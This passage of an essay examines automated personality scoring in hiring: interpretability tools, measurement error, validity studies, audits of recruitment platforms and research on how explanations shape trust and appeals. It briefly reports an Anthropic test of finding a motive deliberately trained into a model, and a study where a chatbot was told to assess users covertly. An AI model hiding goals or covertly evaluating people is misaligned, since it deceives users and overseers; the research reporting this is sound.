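Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence than a probe does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons (individual units in the network) that control a particular behaviour. To test a set, they replaced the activity of all the other candidate neurons with its average and checked whether the behaviour survived. They then did the same to the chosen neurons to see whether the behaviour disappeared. For the simple task of making a verb agree with its subject, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The researchers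 also traced a model's inference about a user's gender to particular neurons, but on an artificial dataset. Judging someone's conscientiousness from a 20-minute interview is likely to be far more complicated than subject-verb agreement.

The newest tools turn activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system with two extra copies of a model, one that writes a description of an activation and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), reports that the descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it.

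These descriptions might one day show that a model had noticed an applicant's sex before it rated her assertiveness, but they would not by themselves show that her sex affected the rating. They can also be false, since the training does not directly reward faithfulness. According to one description, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. In a test where investigators tried to find a motive that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model, those with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for those without it. This improvement helps researchers who can investigate a model at length, but an applicant needs an explanation that is right about her own case.

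These methods also require access to the model's activations. A vendor that sends interview transcripts to another company's model and gets back only text cannot use them.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argued that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the complex model completely would make that model unnecessary. She recommended using a model that people can read instead. As an example, she gave three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

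Rudin's advice fits a questionnaire like Kyle Behm's well. A vendor can score 80 answers by adding up points, and the scoring key is then a complete and faithful explanation of the score. Vendors have commercial reasons to keep the key secret, and applicants who saw it could tailor their answers, but neither objection is technical.

Behavioural data are a harder case because, as Ramon and colleagues point out, even a linear model or a decision tree is difficult to interpret when it has hundreds or thousands of features, most of which are zero for most people. Rudin could reply that the developer should keep only the best few features, which works when features largely repeat each other. But Ramon and colleagues say that many features in behavioural data carry information that the others lack, so dropping them generally makes predictions worse. A vendor could settle this part of the disagreement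 for its own data by training a small readable model and comparing its accuracy with that of the complex one.

A large linear model may still be a good compromise. In the study of Facebook likes, nobody could have made sense of all 55,814 weights, but the average user had liked only 170 pages. If a model adds up one weight for each liked page, that user's score is a constant plus 170 numbers. She could check the sum in a spreadsheet, without relying on a surrogate model, and object to any page she had never liked. But the list would be long and mostly dull, and if the company shortened it to the top five pages, it would again leave out pages that had affected the score.

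This approach is harder to apply to interviews and essays because a person or a program first has to turn the words into features. HiMA-MDD, the depression system that fills in a questionnaire from a recorded interview, could leave out its final statistical adjustment and add up its symptom scores. A patient could then check the total, but to find out why the software gave her a 3 for depressed mood, she would still have to rely on reasons written by a language model.

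## Whether the score measures the trait

Software that rates conscientiousness from job interviews may give higher scores to people who use long words. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) built three such models, each from a separate group of mock interviews, in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*. In all three, a larger share of words with more than six letters raised the score, while words of assent such as "yes" and "OK" lowered it.

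An employer could tell a rejected applicant this, and the explanation would be faithful. But if how often she uses long words reflects her schooling or first language rather than how carefully she works, the test has still assessed her wrongly. To show this, she would need evidence about the test itself, which Kyle Behm lacked.

### The error in a single score

Psychologists express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the scores contain no random error. One way to estimate it is to assess the same people twice and correlate the results. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Another estimate, Cronbach's alpha, needs only one sitting and measures how consistently people answer items meant to reflect the same trait.

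The standard error of measurement (SEM) turns reliability into a margin of error for one person:

$$\text{SEM}=SD\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

*SD* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people, and *r* is the reliability. In the spending study by Ramon and colleagues, the neuroticism questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.96 on a five-point scale and an alpha of 0.85. The SEM is therefore 0.96 × √(1 − 0.85), or 0.37. If errors follow a normal curve, about 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 SEMs, which is 0.73 here. Someone who scores 3.5 therefore has a 95% band from about 2.8 to 4.2.

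For neuroticism, the "high" label started at roughly 3.3, and the error band around a score of 3.5 extends well below that cutoff. The scale averages six statements, so changing one answer by one step moves the score by 0.17, which is enough for a person just above the cutoff to lose the label. This error is in the questionnaire scores, which the spending model was trained to reproduce. Alpha also does not capture week-to-week changes in mood, so the real band is probably wider.

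Scores from automated interviews are less consistent. Hickman and colleagues had 99 people complete two interviews and scored both with the same models. The two scores for a trait correlated at about 0.50 on average for models trained on interviewers' judgments and 0.46 for models trained on self-reports. For the models trained on interviewers' judgments, the correlation was 0.70 for extraversion but only 0.23 for emotional stability.

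With a reliability of 0.50 and normally distributed scores, about 45 of every 100 people whom one interview places in the top third would fall outside it in the other. Some of this change comes from the applicants, who, as Hickman and colleagues point out, practise, calm down or talk about different events the second time. But an employer usually interviews an applicant once and acts on that result.

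### Agreement, separation and prediction

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Evidence of validity usually starts with convergence, which is agreement with another measure of the same trait, such as a questionnaire or ratings by people who have watched the applicant. The score also shouldn't correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. An employer also needs to know whether the score predicts job performance.

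Hickman and colleagues tested whether automated personality scores agreed with other measures, using 1,073 people in three groups who recorded mock interviews and described their own personalities. Observers also rated them from the videos. For people left out of the training, scores from models trained on self-reports correlated with their self-reports at only 0.12 on average, and at 0.01 for conscientiousness. Scores from models trained on observers' ratings correlated with those ratings at 0.40 on average.

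The researchers then applied each model to a group that had answered different interview questions. The averages fell to about 0.08 and 0.37. This test matters because some vendors let employers ask questions other than those used to build the model.

The results for interviewers' ratings are respectable. For extraversion, the software agreed with the raters' combined judgment more closely than individual raters typically agreed with each other. But the raters often disagreed with how people rated themselves. The correlation between raters' scores and self-ratings was 0.33 for extraversion and 0.09 for conscientiousness. A model can therefore predict well how a stranger will rate an applicant's conscientiousness but give an employer almost no information about how she would rate herself.

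The software did not distinguish consistently between traits. In one of the three groups, its scores for different traits correlated with each other about as strongly as each score correlated with the interviewers' rating of the same trait. If a model like this gives an applicant low scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness, both may reflect a single poor general impression.

Hickman and colleagues could test the software's scores only against academic outcomes. In one group, its conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.04 to 0.11 with college grades and 0.11 to 0.21 with high school grades, depending on the model. They cite older research in which personality predicts performance in many jobs, but a vendor cannot use that evidence to support a new score that agrees only weakly with the older measures. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* attributes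 the lack of consensus about such tools to "a dearth of published empirical research". Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* that recruiters may be acting on scores of "limited scientific validity".

Questions designed to bring out a particular trait seem to help measure it. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) had 646 people apply for a fictitious management traineeship. Each person answered two general questions and four designed for particular traits. The conscientiousness question asked about times when their work or workspace was not very organised. At least three trained raters scored every applicant, and the reliability of their ratings on the four trait questions ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. Agreement with self-reports ranged from 0.22 for honesty-humility to 0.42 for extraversion. For conscientiousness it was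 0.41, compared with 0.09 in the earlier study.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the raters' personality scores explained 18% to 27% of the variation in recruiters' judgments of the applicants, compared with 3% to 11% for self-reports. This is weak evidence about job performance. The job did not exist, so nobody's performance in it could be measured. The recruiters had also watched the same videos as the raters, so a fluent, confident speaker could have impressed both groups.

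### What an AUC of 0.64 means for the people flagged

Ramon and colleagues reported the accuracy of their spending models as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who is high on the trait than to a randomly chosen person who is not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and their results ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. The best result was for high productivity, a component of conscientiousness that the questionnaire measures with just two statements.

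The share of people flagged as productive who really are productive depends on how common the trait is and how many people the employer flags, as well as the AUC. An AUC of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64% of the flagged people are productive. Suppose 300 people apply, 100 are truly high on the trait, and the employer flags the 100 with the highest scores. The calculation below assumes that the scores of the truly high group and of everyone else follow normal curves with the same spread.

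1. Find how far apart the two groups' averages are. For an AUC of 0.64 the distance is √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.64), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. This gives 1.414 × 0.358, or 0.51 standard deviations.
2. Find the cut-off that flags a third of all applicants. If the average of the other 200 people is 0 and the average of the truly high group is 0.51, the cut-off is about 0.61.
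3. Count the people above it. They are about 46% of the truly high group (46 people) and 27% of the others (54 people).

Of the 100 applicants the model flags, 46 are flagged correctly, compared with 33 if names were picked at random. The model also misses 54 of the 100 applicants who are high on the trait. In the study, being high on the trait meant only that people had rated themselves highly on the questionnaire.

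A stricter cut-off raises the share of correct flags less than one might expect. If the employer flags only the top tenth, about 54 in 100 flags are correct. The share is lower for rarer conditions. If only one person in ten has the condition and the software flags the top tenth, an AUC of 0.64 means about 20 in 100 flags are correct, which is a reason for caution about screening for mental illness in this way.

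Ramon and colleagues call their best models' performance decent, and it compares well with that in other studies of spending data. Getting 46 right instead of 33 could be worth money to a company choosing whom to show an advertisement, but it is poor grounds for rejecting an applicant. Everyone wrongly flagged could still receive a faithful explanation of how their shopping produced the result.

### Language models as assessors

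Language models can score personality without training on questionnaire results, and their scores can be highly repeatable. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Facebook posts of 1,000 people and asked for Big Five scores three times. The repeated scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.96, but their average correlation with the users' own questionnaire scores was only 0.29.

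A vendor could truthfully advertise such scores as consistent. Random error in the questionnaires cannot explain most of the gap, because a perfect measure of a trait would still correlate at about 0.92 with a questionnaire that has a reliability of 0.85. The models also rated women as more conscientious than men on average, but the users' own answers did not show this difference.

Conversation gives a model more information about a person. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 people send 15 messages each to a GPT-4 chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to assess the user's personality, its scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.44 on average. The correlation fell to 0.22 when they told it only to get acquainted with the user, and to 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. They told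 the assessing chatbot not to reveal that it was evaluating anyone, and users found it about as pleasant as the one that was getting acquainted with them.

In the newest of these experiments, Matšenas and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 from guided conversations. Only 33 people took part, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval around the lowest runs from about 0.04 to 0.64.

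The table uses these correlations to estimate how many of every 100 people whom the system places in the top third on a trait would also score in the top third on the questionnaire. The estimates assume that both sets of scores follow normal curves.

| System | Correlation with self-report | Also in the questionnaire's top third, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 33 |
| Video model trained on self-reports (Hickman and colleagues) | 0.12 | 38 |
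| Chatbot acting as an assistant (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 38 |
| Chatbot getting acquainted (Peters and colleagues) | 0.22 | 42 |
| Facebook posts (Peters and Matz) | 0.29 | 45 |
| Chatbot told to assess (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 52 |
| Guided conversations (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.38–0.58 | 49–59 |

Zhang and colleagues compared language models' scores with trained observers' ratings instead of self-reports. GPT-4, which they had not trained for the task, had a mean squared error of 0.64 on a five-point scale, against 0.12 for the best specialised system. Two different video models had identical errors on all four traits, averaging 0.21. The most likely reason is that both gave every applicant roughly the average score. If so, GPT-4's error was about three times that of a system that ignores the applicant. GPT-4 might still have ranked people sensibly if it was too harsh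 or too generous with everyone, but the paper doesn't report the correlations needed to check this.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well interpret interviews better, but they still cannot recover what an applicant never revealed. The unsolved problems Li and colleagues list include sensitivity to prompt wording, instability over time and too little testing across cultures. A vendor that rewrites its prompt or switches to a newer model therefore needs new evidence, because the old study tested a different instrument.

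### Audits of commercial products

Outsiders can check a product's reliability without knowing anyone's true personality. They only have to submit the same person twice, or change something that should not affect the score.

Alene Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from CVs and social media profiles. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction in AI Hiring* (2022), they reported that Crystal often scored the same CV differently as a PDF and as plain text. They concluded that neither product was stable enough to count as a valid test. In 2021, reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a video tool from the Munich company Retorio. An actress's personality scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and a bookshelf in the background also affected the scores.

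The most recent audit concerns CV scoring, not personality, but many of the same employers' decisions depend on it. *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes the campaign group Privacy International's trial of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then applied to each with the same CV.

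Talenteria gave identical legal CVs scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The group later set the platform to reject anyone below 6. Two of the identical legal candidates had scored below 6, so the rule would have rejected them but not the others with the same CV. The platform also applied the rule inconsistently. It left those two candidates unsorted, and it rejected two technologists who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

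Scores also varied when researchers read out the same scripted answers in repeated video interviews, with the legal officer's ranging from 4.9 to 6.0. The platforms' written summaries differed between identical candidates too. One summary listed less than three years of relevant experience and a lack of depth in human rights as weaknesses, next to a score of 7 out of 10. A rejected applicant who received only one score and one summary could not notice these differences.

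Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is expected when AI evaluates qualitative material, and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. That is a reasonable point, but a score such as 7.23 looks far more exact than a recruiter's opinion. The audit used a free trial and two real people's CVs, so it cannot establish how often paying customers have the problem. Talenteria also said it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and changed its scoring logic, so the audit, like any favourable study of the earlier version, may no longer describe the product.

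### No true value to check against

No observation can confirm how conscientious a person is, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid and a doctor can often confirm a scan with a biopsy. Hickman and colleagues assume that people have a true level of each trait, and they treat self-reports and interviewers' ratings as two imperfect measures of it.

Suppose an applicant is rejected for low conscientiousness, then scores high on the same questionnaire that the vendor used to train its model. By the vendor's own standard, the model's score for her seems to be wrong, because the model was trained to predict questionnaire scores. The vendor will reply that applicants exaggerate when a job is at stake, which is a real problem with self-reports. But the vendor is then dismissing her self-report after using those of thousands of volunteers to build the score she is challenging.

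A vendor that trains on observers' ratings avoids this inconsistency, but it predicts the impression that people make on strangers, and observers can share the same errors. Peters and Matz had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their users. On conscientiousness, the language models' scores correlated more strongly with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' self-ratings. The users may have misjudged themselves, or the friends and the models may have relied on the same misleading cues, and the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

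An explanation that makes sense is weak evidence that a score measures the trait, because an explanation for the opposite result can make sense too. Ramon and colleagues suggest using their rules to judge scores this way when there is no true value to check them against. Their model associates buying clothes with conscientiousness, for example, and they cite research in which conscientious people take more interest in their appearance. If the model had associated buying clothes with low conscientiousness, a psychologist could have explained that just as easily, by treating frequent clothes shopping as a sign of poor self-control.

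## What explanations do to trust

A recruiter who reads a sensible explanation of a low conscientiousness score may trust the score more, whether or not the score is right. Trust is an attitude, in this case her belief that the score is probably correct. Reliance is acting on the score, for example by rejecting the applicant. She might distrust the software and still rely on it because her manager expects her to. Trustworthiness is a property of the software and depends on how good its scores are. An explanation can change how much the recruiter trusts and relies on the software, but it doesn't change how trustworthy the software is.

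Trust is warranted when people accept outputs that are right and reject those that are wrong. Suppose software recommends whether to interview each of 100 applicants and is right about 75 of them. The table uses invented numbers to show how many recommendations a recruiter accepts and rejects without explanations and with them.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right (75) | 60, then 67 | 15, then 8 |
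| Recommendation wrong (25) | 10, then 17 | 15, then 8 |

With explanations, she accepts 84 recommendations instead of 70, and she would probably report more trust in the software. But she makes 75 correct decisions either way (60 + 15 without explanations, 67 + 8 with them), the same number she would make by accepting every recommendation unread. She also catches only 8 of the software's 25 mistakes instead of 15, so a good applicant with a wrong score is less likely to have the error caught. A useful explanation would have led her to accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

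### Recruiters and clinicians

Five online experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees tested a situation similar to this example. Each person judged 16 CVs for a senior post at a car company, half of them from suitable candidates. Some received advice that was right 75% of the time. People without advice judged about 70% of the CVs correctly, and those with advice did worse than that when the advice was wrong. They followed roughly 40% of the wrong advice, which affected about a tenth of all their decisions. HR employees followed wrong advice about as often as students did.

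In three of the experiments, some people also saw an explanation of the advice, either a heatmap that coloured the influential words in the CV or a set of bars showing how far the candidate met each criterion. Neither explanation significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, even without a time limit. Neither made them follow it more often, so the result was less harmful than the one in the table. But the bars should have made mistakes easy to spot, since a verdict of "unsuitable" obviously contradicts a full set of green bars. A recruiter looking at a personality score has no list of criteria to compare it with.

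Experiments on other tasks have produced mixed results. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, cite many in which explanations improved people's decisions, and others in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs. They also cite work documenting the risk of over-reliance on clinical decision support. In their own experiment, 200 people used software that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the software felt, but not how well people predicted its answers. Higher trust was associated with fewer correct predictions. Schuff and colleagues compare this with research in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. If they are right, recruiters' own reports are a poor test of whether an explanation helped them.

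Health care has the same gap between hopes and evidence. Developers expect explanations to give clinicians appropriate trust in a system and so encourage its adoption, but a clinic can adopt a system that its staff trust too much. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. They began their final selection with 274 papers on health applications, but 84 contained no user study and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. Citing earlier work, they write in their introduction that the value of explanation methods "still needs to be proven in practice".

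How sensible an explanation looks can affect trust separately from how well the system works. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, although they had seen how often it was right. Language models make this a practical problem because they can write sensible-looking reasons for almost any score. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) warns that such reasons can create false confidence, and calls presenting them as explanations a dark pattern (a design that misleads users).

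Explanations can also lower trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time, and no explanation was enough to make people trust one that was right 3% of the time. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software that plans its actions from explicit beliefs and goals. People trusted the software less with full explanations than with none, even though it deserved their trust, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex. Explanations of why the software had chosen one action over another produced more trust than full ones.

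The 3% result is reassuring only if users can see the mistakes. People soon notice when a classifier mislabels nearly everything they see, but a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. A plausible explanation may therefore influence her more than it would influence someone who can check the answer.

### Applicants told about an automated interview

Studies of job applicants have mostly measured perceived fairness, privacy concern and attraction to the employer. In *Spare me the details*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) asked 124 German students to imagine applying for a job and then showed them a video of an automated interview. Before the video, one group read what the software would analyse, such as eye contact, gestures and pauses in speech. Another read why the employer was using it, for example to infer extraversion and so help judge whether someone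 suited the job. A third group read both, and a fourth read neither. The table gives the average ratings.

| Information received | Fairness (1–5) | Privacy concern (1–7) | Attraction to employer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.72 | 4.38 | 2.95 |
| What the software analyses | 2.31 | 5.07 | 2.63 |
| Why the employer uses it | 3.00 | 4.49 | 3.06 |
| Both | 2.81 | 4.85 | 2.99 |

Students who were told only what the software analysed were the most worried about privacy and found the interview the creepiest. Adding the employer's reasons improved perceived fairness, but students who received information were no more attracted to the employer than those who received none. Being told more did not make the process seem more transparent either. With only 31 people in each group, small differences between the averages could easily be due to chance. Langer and colleagues also cite a 2009 meta-analysis,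 a statistical summary of many experiments, in which information about selection procedures generally improved applicants' reactions. But two earlier experiments with automated interviews had also found that such information could worsen reactions.

An employer that wanted to please applicants would therefore explain why it uses the software and leave out what the software analyses. But an applicant with a facial palsy or a stammer needs to know what it analyses to see that the interview might assess her inaccurately. The explanation that applicants preferred also relies on the claim that the software can infer extraversion, and she cannot check whether that claim is valid. The applicants who reacted worst may have done so because they understood the assessment better.

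The students read this information before the interview. In *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), 921 Austrians imagined being rejected after an interview. All read about an unpleasant application process with overly personal questions. Half were told that an AI system had conducted the interview and made the selection, and half that a human recruiter had. Some of the rejection letters explained that the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

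People who imagined being rejected by AI rated both the outcome and the process as fairer when they were given an explanation, and were more willing to recommend the company. Their average rating for the fairness of the outcome rose from 1.86 to 2.18 on a five-point scale, the same as the rating for a human recruiter who gave no explanation. The rating for the process rose by about 0.4, although the letter described only the successful candidates and did not justify the personal questions. A real applicant could not have checked whether the description was true.

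The explanations made people less unhappy, but even with them, all the average ratings stayed below the midpoint of 3. The highest was 2.32, for the fairness of a process run by a human who explained the rejection.

Individual feedback might be more useful than a general justification. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, had 180 people try an automated interview with different kinds of feedback and different options for changing their answers. People found motivational feedback supportive, evaluative feedback helpful but distant, and a combination of the two sometimes unclear. The experiment measured how the feedback felt, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed a mistaken evaluation.

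### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can improve people's reactions without containing any information. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the person asked to copy five pages, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the person asked to copy 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference.

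Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app still recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations and ten received real ones about calories and nutritional values. The other ten read empty statements, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

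| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The empty statements affected what people did as well as what they said. The four people who chose the salad after reading them wanted the best result for the mother and gave more weight to the algorithm than to her tastes. But the groups were tiny, everyone had a background in IT, and little depended on the choice. The photocopier result for the larger request is a reason to doubt that empty statements would satisfy someone who has just lost a job opportunity as easily.

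Later experiments support both views. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several in which empty explanations increased agreement with an AI system or caused misplaced trust. In another, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations for an AI's answers about whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. These people followed the AI less often than people who saw no explanation.

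Testing what people can do with an explanation separates real explanations from empty ones more clearly than asking whether they like it. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes earlier work on chess puzzles in which people did significantly better on tests after receiving explanations they could act on than after receiving empty ones. An employer that measures only applicants' satisfaction could easily miss this difference.

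### Explanation, oversight and a chance to object

In most of these experiments, people had no way to challenge the decision. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of explanations, human oversight and a right to contest. Its 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some versions included an explanation, which gave the weight of each factor and described changes that would have led to approval. In some versions, a bank employee checked decisions when the software was unsure. Depending on the version, Kim had no appeal, could object and add information, or could get a completely new decision from a different person.

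The researchers measured two kinds of perceived fairness. Informational fairness concerns whether Kim received a thorough and understandable account. Procedural fairness concerns the process, including whether it was consistent and unbiased, gave Kim a voice and allowed mistakes to be corrected.

- Explanations raised informational fairness but had little effect on procedural fairness, apart from making the process seem more consistent.
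- A chance to contest raised procedural fairness, and the two kinds of appeal did about equally well.
- Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. It even slightly lowered people's ratings of the process as consistent and unbiased.

Procedural fairness was the stronger predictor of whether people considered the process fair overall, so a bank that offered an explanation but no appeal would improve the part of fairness that mattered less to them. The benefit of an appeal did not seem to depend on whether Kim had received an explanation. This is surprising because Kim would need to know the reasons for the decision to argue against them, but people may have valued the option to appeal without thinking about how to use it.

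People did not feel that Kim had been heard, even when there was an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for Kim's voice in the process was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new human decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also negative throughout. Because the appeal was imaginary, these ratings do not measure whether the reviewer would actually have corrected a mistake.

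### Satisfaction and scrutiny

People who are satisfied with an explanation have little reason to object, so explanations that build trust could make contestation less likely. Companies may welcome this, and *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) mentions fewer disputes as one reason decision makers want users' trust. The nutrition app shows that people can be easily satisfied, and Yurrita and colleagues found a hint that this may be most true of those least able to check an explanation. In an exploratory analysis, explanations improved perceived informational fairness much more among people who knew little about AI than among those who knew more.

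Explanations can also prompt scrutiny. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues showed 58 people several kinds of explanation for a refused loan and asked what they would contest. The most common answer, given by 28 people, was the factors behind the decision and their weights. In the main experiment, 51 of the 134 people who saw an explanation still wanted to know more about the process or the software.

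One reply to the worry about satisfaction is that people seldom use a process they do not trust. An applicant who thinks nobody will read her objection is unlikely to write one. Sakib and colleagues studied 18,285 Reddit posts and comments about automated interviews and interviewed 17 people. They concluded that applicants who accepted these interviews mostly did so reluctantly rather than out of trust, and that some used workarounds or deception. About 25% of the Reddit entries concerned disrespect and 24% concerned how to present oneself strategically, while 14% expressed acceptance. None of the researchers' six categories was about challenging a result, although some entries may have mentioned it.

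The worry is about trust in the score, which discourages objections, while the reply is about trust in the people who review objections, which encourages them. For rejected applicants, the evidence favours the reply. Explained rejections still received poor ratings, so most applicants who don't object probably have some reason other than being satisfied. A lack of trust in the process fits better with the workarounds and the low ratings for Kim's voice, although none of these studies counted objections.

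Satisfaction is more dangerous when a wrong assessment causes no obvious loss. If an app wrongly tells someone that she shows no signs of depression and gives a soothing reason, she may never question it. A recruiter who trusts the score too much is also less likely to take an applicant's objection seriously.

Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that researchers should consider people's right to contest decisions when judging how explanations affect perceived fairness. One way to do this would be to give people real assessments, some with deliberate errors, and a working way to appeal. A good explanation would increase objections to the wrong assessments without increasing objections to the right ones. The results would fit the earlier two-by-two table, with the assessed person in place of the recruiter.

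### From imagined rejections to real ones

Most participants in these experiments had no personal stake in the decision. Yurrita and colleagues deliberately used a fictional customer, because people tend to judge a process as less fair when it goes against them. This makes the effect of an explanation easier to isolate, but an explanation may have less effect on a real applicant who is disappointed by the outcome.

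The use of students seems a smaller problem. Langer, König and colleagues (2019), in *Highly automated interviews*, found only small differences between students' and employees' reactions, and students and HR employees behaved similarly in the CV experiments. *Rejected by an AI?* adapted its letters from research on human recruiters published in 2001. That research included a field experiment, as well as two imagined scenarios, and found that explanations generally improved perceived fairness. Explanations therefore probably improve perceived fairness among real applicants too, but the size of the effect may differ.

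Real applicants may also receive explanations that are less clear than the texts in the experiments. Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers and job applicants across Europe for *Transparency in the datafied workplace*. They found that transparency measures were fragmented and procedural, and that how to opt out was often unclear.

The scenarios are least informative about whether people would object, because nobody in them had to spend time on an appeal, find evidence or worry that a complaint would hurt a later application to the same company. Kyle Behm, who did object, had help from a lawyer in his family.

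## Which information gives grounds to overturn an assessment

An applicant who objects to an assessment needs evidence. The model built by Ramon and colleagues predicted high neuroticism for Person d, based on their spending. Suppose that a retailer rejected Person d because of this prediction. (No employer took part in the study, so the retailer is invented, as are the details of Person d's life below.) Person d would have only the counterfactual explanation, which listed purchases in "Shops" and spending on subscriptions.

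Person d could cut down on subscriptions and apply again, which Huang and Grote call recourse. Person d could also argue that no retailer should choose cashiers by their shopping, which raises a question of justification. Or they could say that the retailer is wrong about them, which is contestation. Huang and Grote think each response requires different information.

A person who seeks recourse accepts the past decision, so a counterfactual is suitable if they can change the features it mentions. Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Experts have to supply the evidence on this question, and the developer and the deployer bear the burden of proof. Most of what psychologists know about a test's validity is evidence of this kind.

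A person who contests an assessment is challenging one past decision and bears the burden of proof. A model can be good enough to use and still be wrong about that person.

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". Such information includes explanations, but a statement of how uncertain the model was about Person d would also count.

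They distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that someone should review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. The difference matters because some evidence that justifies a review doesn't show that the result was wrong. Their own definition uses the triggering standard.

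### When an explanation clashes with intuition

An explanation can expose an error by conflicting with something a person already believes. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. Their model rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely.

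In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) called intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a model and judging whether its decisions are defensible. They thought intuition was a poor bridge because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that defy it. A strange explanation may reveal either a mistake or a real but surprising pattern. They recommended also asking how and why the developers had built the model.

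Intuition is especially weak in Person d's case. Few people have firm beliefs about how subscriptions relate to neuroticism, and finding the connection absurd does not rule it out.

Freiesleben and colleagues set this problem aside and ask how much a clash would prove if the intuition were correct. To answer, they separate three things that people might mean by "the decision":

$$d^*=y \qquad d(x)=1 \text{ if } p(x)>\tau \qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=1 \text{ if } \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

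- *d\** is the decision that fits the facts. Here *y* is 1 if Person d really is highly neurotic and 0 if not.
- *d(x)* is the decision that the person's true data *x* support. It depends on the true probability *p(x)* that someone with those data is highly neurotic, and on the cut-off *τ*.
- *d̂(x̃)* is the decision the model made, using its own estimate of the probability and the data on record, either of which may be wrong.

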